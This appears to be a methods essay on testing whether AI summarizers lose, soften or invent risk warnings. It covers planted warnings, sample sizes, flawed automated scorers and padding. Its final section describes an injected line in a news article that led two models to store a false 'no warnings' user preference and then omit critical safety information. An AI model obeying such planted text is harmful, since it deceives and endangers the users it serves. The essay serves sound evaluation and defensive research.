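1. **List the warnings.** Before anyone sees a summary, experts mark every warning in each source and split it into its parts: event, likelihood, severity, condition, confidence and dissent. They should work from the full source. *LABEL* (2026) found that some drug labels contain warnings about rare harms or particular groups of patients that neither Wikipedia nor the research database PubMed mentions. For the antifungal drug ketoconazole, one of these is a dangerous heart rhythm.
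2. **Plant matched warnings.** Writers add a warning to each document in several versions that differ in one feature at a time. The chance of overtopping could be 1 in 5 or 1 in 200. The water could flood the town or an empty car park, the wording could be firm or hedged, and the warning could appear on page 2 or page 27. Two settings for each of four features make 16 versions. Cahyono used the same principle, changing only what an assistant remembered about the user, so that any difference in the answers had to come from that.
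3. **Fix several lengths.** Each model summarizes each version in, say, 50, 100 and 200 words. Otherwise a model could win by writing more. The instructions should also describe the reader in the same terms every time.
4. **Score each part.** A scorer marks every part of the warning as kept, softened, overstated or dropped.
5. **Compare with people.** Professionals who normally write such summaries get the same documents, lengths and a realistic amount of time.
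6. **Check the scorers.** Experts grade a share of the summaries without seeing the scorers' marks.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) offers a useful template for the fourth step. It tested whether the user's constraints survived when AI agents summarized their own long conversations to save space. A model saw only the summary and a list of constraints, marked each constraint as preserved, dropped or contradicted, and quoted the words that supported its verdict. The quotation lets a person check a verdict of "preserved" in seconds. For warnings, the model also needs the extra categories for softening and overstatement.

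Another radiology rule, from Corbière and colleagues, counts any hedge on a critical finding as an error. This is reasonable when the radiologist was certain, but a warning about a tail risk should contain a hedge. The scorer therefore has to check whether the summary expresses the same degree of uncertainty as the source.

An especially informative test would plant two otherwise identical warnings with the same expected loss of $20 million: a 20% chance of losing $100 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $4 billion. If a model kept the likelier warning much more often, it would show the consequence neglect that Friedman and Zeckhauser described in people. If it kept both equally often, low probability alone would probably not be the problem, and researchers could look more closely at hedging and position.

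The test scores only the text of a summary. Researchers could also count how often a summary changes a reader's decision and compare that with how often rereading changes it, as Lee and colleagues did with company filings, but a remote risk shifts a reader's probabilities too little to affect the count. Readers can also fill some gaps from their own knowledge. They might know about generators and carbon monoxide, for example, though they couldn't guess that a particular gate sticks. When Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user and state a plan after reading an answer, 20 to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition, including those in which many answers had lost critical items.

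### How many trials a test needs

If a summarizer loses a fraction p of warnings, and the trials are independent, the chance that it loses none in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A summarizer that loses 3% of severe warnings has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing a 100-document test without losing any. By convention, statisticians rule out only the loss rates that would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. Under that convention, a perfect result supports the following claims.

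| Trials without a loss | Highest loss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no warnings are lost in testing, the highest plausible loss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if no warnings are lost and 473 if one is.

Comparing two kinds of warning also takes large samples. If a model loses 10% of likely warnings and 20% of unlikely ones, a test needs about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running 300 trials for each of the 16 planted versions would take 4,800 documents at every length. Evaluators could use fewer documents by running 300 trials only for the most important combination, a hedged warning of an unlikely, severe event placed deep in the document, and fewer for the rest.

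These calculations assume that each trial is independent, and warnings in the same document are not. If a model skims an appendix, it may lose all ten warnings there at once. Warnings can also compete, because a summary with a fixed length has less room for the second after it has covered the first. A common correction for the first problem divides the number of warnings by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of warnings per document and ρ is the correlation between their fates. With 30 documents, ten warnings in each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, 300 warnings provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. A perfect result would then still allow a loss rate of about 3.6%, not 1%.

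The safest design plants one warning in each document and uses a different warning each time. Planting the same sentence about a spillway gate in three hundred reports would show only how the model treats that sentence. Repeated runs on one document also add little information, because models prioritize nearly the same information each time.

When a test reuses documents, the margin of error has to account for the reuse. Cahyono collected two answers to each question, which made 200 per model in each main condition, but calculated the margins by repeatedly resampling the 100 scenarios. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) similarly groups results by prompt. But resampling fails in the case that matters most here, when the test finds no losses. Every resample then also contains none, so the method gives a margin of error of zero. The tester has to use the formula above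 instead, counting documents rather than answers.

### Whether to trust an automated scorer

Thousands of summaries are too many for experts to read closely, so a language model would have to do most of the scoring. When losses are rare, its mistakes can badly distort the measured loss rate. Suppose a summarizer loses 10 of 1,000 warnings, and the scorer catches 80% of the losses but wrongly flags 5% of the kept warnings as lost. It will flag about 58 warnings, only eight of them really lost, and miss the other two losses. The published loss rate would be nearly six times the true rate.

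Current scorers may do worse than that. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried eight existing kinds of checker on their 80 pairs of summaries. The best scored 0.640, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, though several were local adaptations of the published methods and the models behind them were small. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, the best single-prompt design ranked a medical note missing a critical fact below the complete note 68% of the time, compared with 57% when the missing fact was peripheral. Even 68% is a poor basis for a safety claim. Scorers do better when they look for one listed fact at a time, as they would in the proposed test.

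Agreement between scorers can also look much better than it is. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of cases on which two scorers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose two scorers each read 100 summaries and report two losses, but not the same two. They agree on 96 of the 100. By luck they would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, so κ is about −0.02. They have agreed on nearly everything except which warnings were lost.

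Raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small models labeled medical answers. Two of them agreed 97.58% of the time on whether an answer suggested a test or a specialist, but their kappa was 0.000 because nearly all the labels were "no". Those labels concerned treatment advice, not omissions, but labels for lost warnings would be just as lopsided. Cahyono's two scorers had a kappa of 0.63 on whether critical items were present. They agreed just as often, about 81% of the time, on whether an answer admitted leaving something out, but kappa was only 0.25. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes one model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

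Liu, Qiu and colleagues recommend adding more scorers, a common remedy. This helps show when a result depends on the choice of scorer, but several models can make the same mistake. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four models were more lenient than clinicians in judging whether answers expressed enough uncertainty, and pooling their verdicts did no better than using the best single model.

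The measured loss also depends on how the scorers' verdicts are combined. Cahyono counted an item as missing only if both scorers agreed that it was. That is a cautious way to show that omissions exist, but in a safety test it would count every disputed warning as kept. A tester who wants to put an upper limit on losses should count a warning as missing if either scorer says it is, and send each disputed case to an expert.

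However, experts who use the same flawed scoring guide as a model can confirm its mistakes. Gringras scored responses with two models. One followed a detailed protocol and found some harm from omission in 551 responses. The other used a simpler guide and scored 477 of those responses zero. Two physicians who used the simpler guide each agreed with that model at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras traces the problem to a rule in the guide that limited the harm score for any refusal that referred the user to practical help. Experts in a warning test should therefore first say, in their own words, what the reader of each summary has lost.

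Evaluators should also confirm that the planted warnings are as serious as intended. For *RadMatch*, Corbière and colleagues planted up to seven errors in each radiology report and meant all of them to be significant. Radiologists who didn't know what had been planted found 1,582 errors of all kinds and considered only 29% of them significant.

Experts could check the scorer's work by reading every reported loss, a random sample of the warnings marked as kept, and some summaries from which a tester had secretly deleted the warning. The deletions would show how often the scorer misses a loss, without anyone having to wait for rare losses to occur.

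### The cost of keeping too much

A summarizer could pass every test described so far by repeating every warning it finds. Gringras describes the same incentive among doctors. In a 2005 survey of 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, because the law punishes a missed test far more than a needless one. A test that penalizes only lost warnings would similarly reward summarizers for including needless ones.

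Readers who see many false or trivial alarms can start to ignore all alarms, a problem called alert fatigue. The evidence from AI summaries is indirect. Fewer than three in ten of OmitEHR's top-ranked omissions convinced both clinicians who reviewed them, and CARE flagged about two-thirds of the sentences in some long hospital records. Lin et al. and Bedi et al. measured how much their software flagged and how much of it was right, but not whether clinicians stopped reading the flags after a month of use. To test that, researchers would need to run a longer study, vary the number of trivial warnings, and record how often readers acted on the serious one.

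False warnings are common enough to matter. Corbière and colleagues compared AI reports on CT scans with a standard "normal" report written without looking at the scan. Most of the 13 models made a larger number of significant errors than the standard report, because their unsupported findings outnumbered the real findings they reported correctly.

The score from Baharoon and colleagues shows how to count both kinds of error. When the source contains at least one significant finding, the basic formula is

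S = (C − F) / W,

where C is the weight of the findings that the report gets right, F is the weight of the false ones, and W is the total weight of the real ones. With tier weights for the dam, W is 2. A summary that includes all three warnings but invents two urgent ones scores (2 − 2) / 2 = 0, the same as a summary with no warnings at all. Whether two false alarms really cancel out a true flood warning is debatable, and the answer depends on what the official would do about each. It would be clearer to publish three rates side by side: warnings lost, warnings invented and warnings inflated.

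The fixed length limits padding because every trivial warning takes space from something else. Some incentive to pad remains, so a test should also record what ordinary content the summary lost. Without a length limit, padding can be extensive. Corbière and colleagues report that when developers used another radiology score, GREEN, to train a model, it rewarded reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

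### How a test can mislead

Planted text may stand out. If the dam report is dry and the planted sentence is dramatic, a model may keep the sentence for its style. But if 39 pages describe a gate that works perfectly and one planted sentence says that it jams, a careful summarizer might reasonably drop the sentence as a mistake. Testers therefore have to adjust the rest of the document to fit the planted sentence. For their benchmark of radiology reports, Corbière and colleagues had a model rewrite each report in a single style while it introduced the errors, which made the errors harder to spot by their wording. Testers could also ask experts to pick out the planted sentences and rewrite any that they identify too easily. Changing only the number in a genuine warning is even less likely to make it stand out, but this method can't test kinds of warnings that the documents don't already contain.

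A tool may also score well by adding stock disclaimers, such as "rare but serious events are possible; consult the full report". Cahyono's results show that a model can acknowledge leaving something out without including the missing information. In one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had stored notes that the user was anxious and liked short answers, and the user asked it to keep things simple. It left out a critical item in 68% of answers. With an extra instruction never to drop information that could change a decision, and to mention when it had left details out, the share of answers with an unacknowledged gap fell from 54% to 5%, but 58% still lacked a critical item. Having the model first list the points the user had to know, without seeing the notes about the user, reduced the 58% to 44%.

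The scorer should give credit only for details specific to the source, such as the gate, the town or the 1 in 200. To check this, testers can include documents with no severe warning, where any alarm is false. They can also score a dummy summary that gives the same general cautions for every document, much as Corbière and colleagues scored a report written without the scan. If the dummy earns any points, the scoring is too generous.

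Once a test becomes public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. It would help to keep some of the documents secret, replace them regularly, and plant new kinds of danger each time.

Finally, a model may behave differently in daily use than in a simple test. With neutral notes about the user, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out a critical item in 16% of Cahyono's scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 7%. Cahyono then had each model summarize a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek both saved a note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, although the user had only asked for a summary. In later conversations, the share of answers with a critical omission rose to 93% for Gemini and 84% for DeepSeek. When asked about the generator, Gemini replied, "Under an eave or awning." GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the line, and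 their answers didn't change. A buyer who tested all four models without stored notes would not have seen this difference, so the test should include the memory, instructions and other documents that the summarizer will have in daily use.
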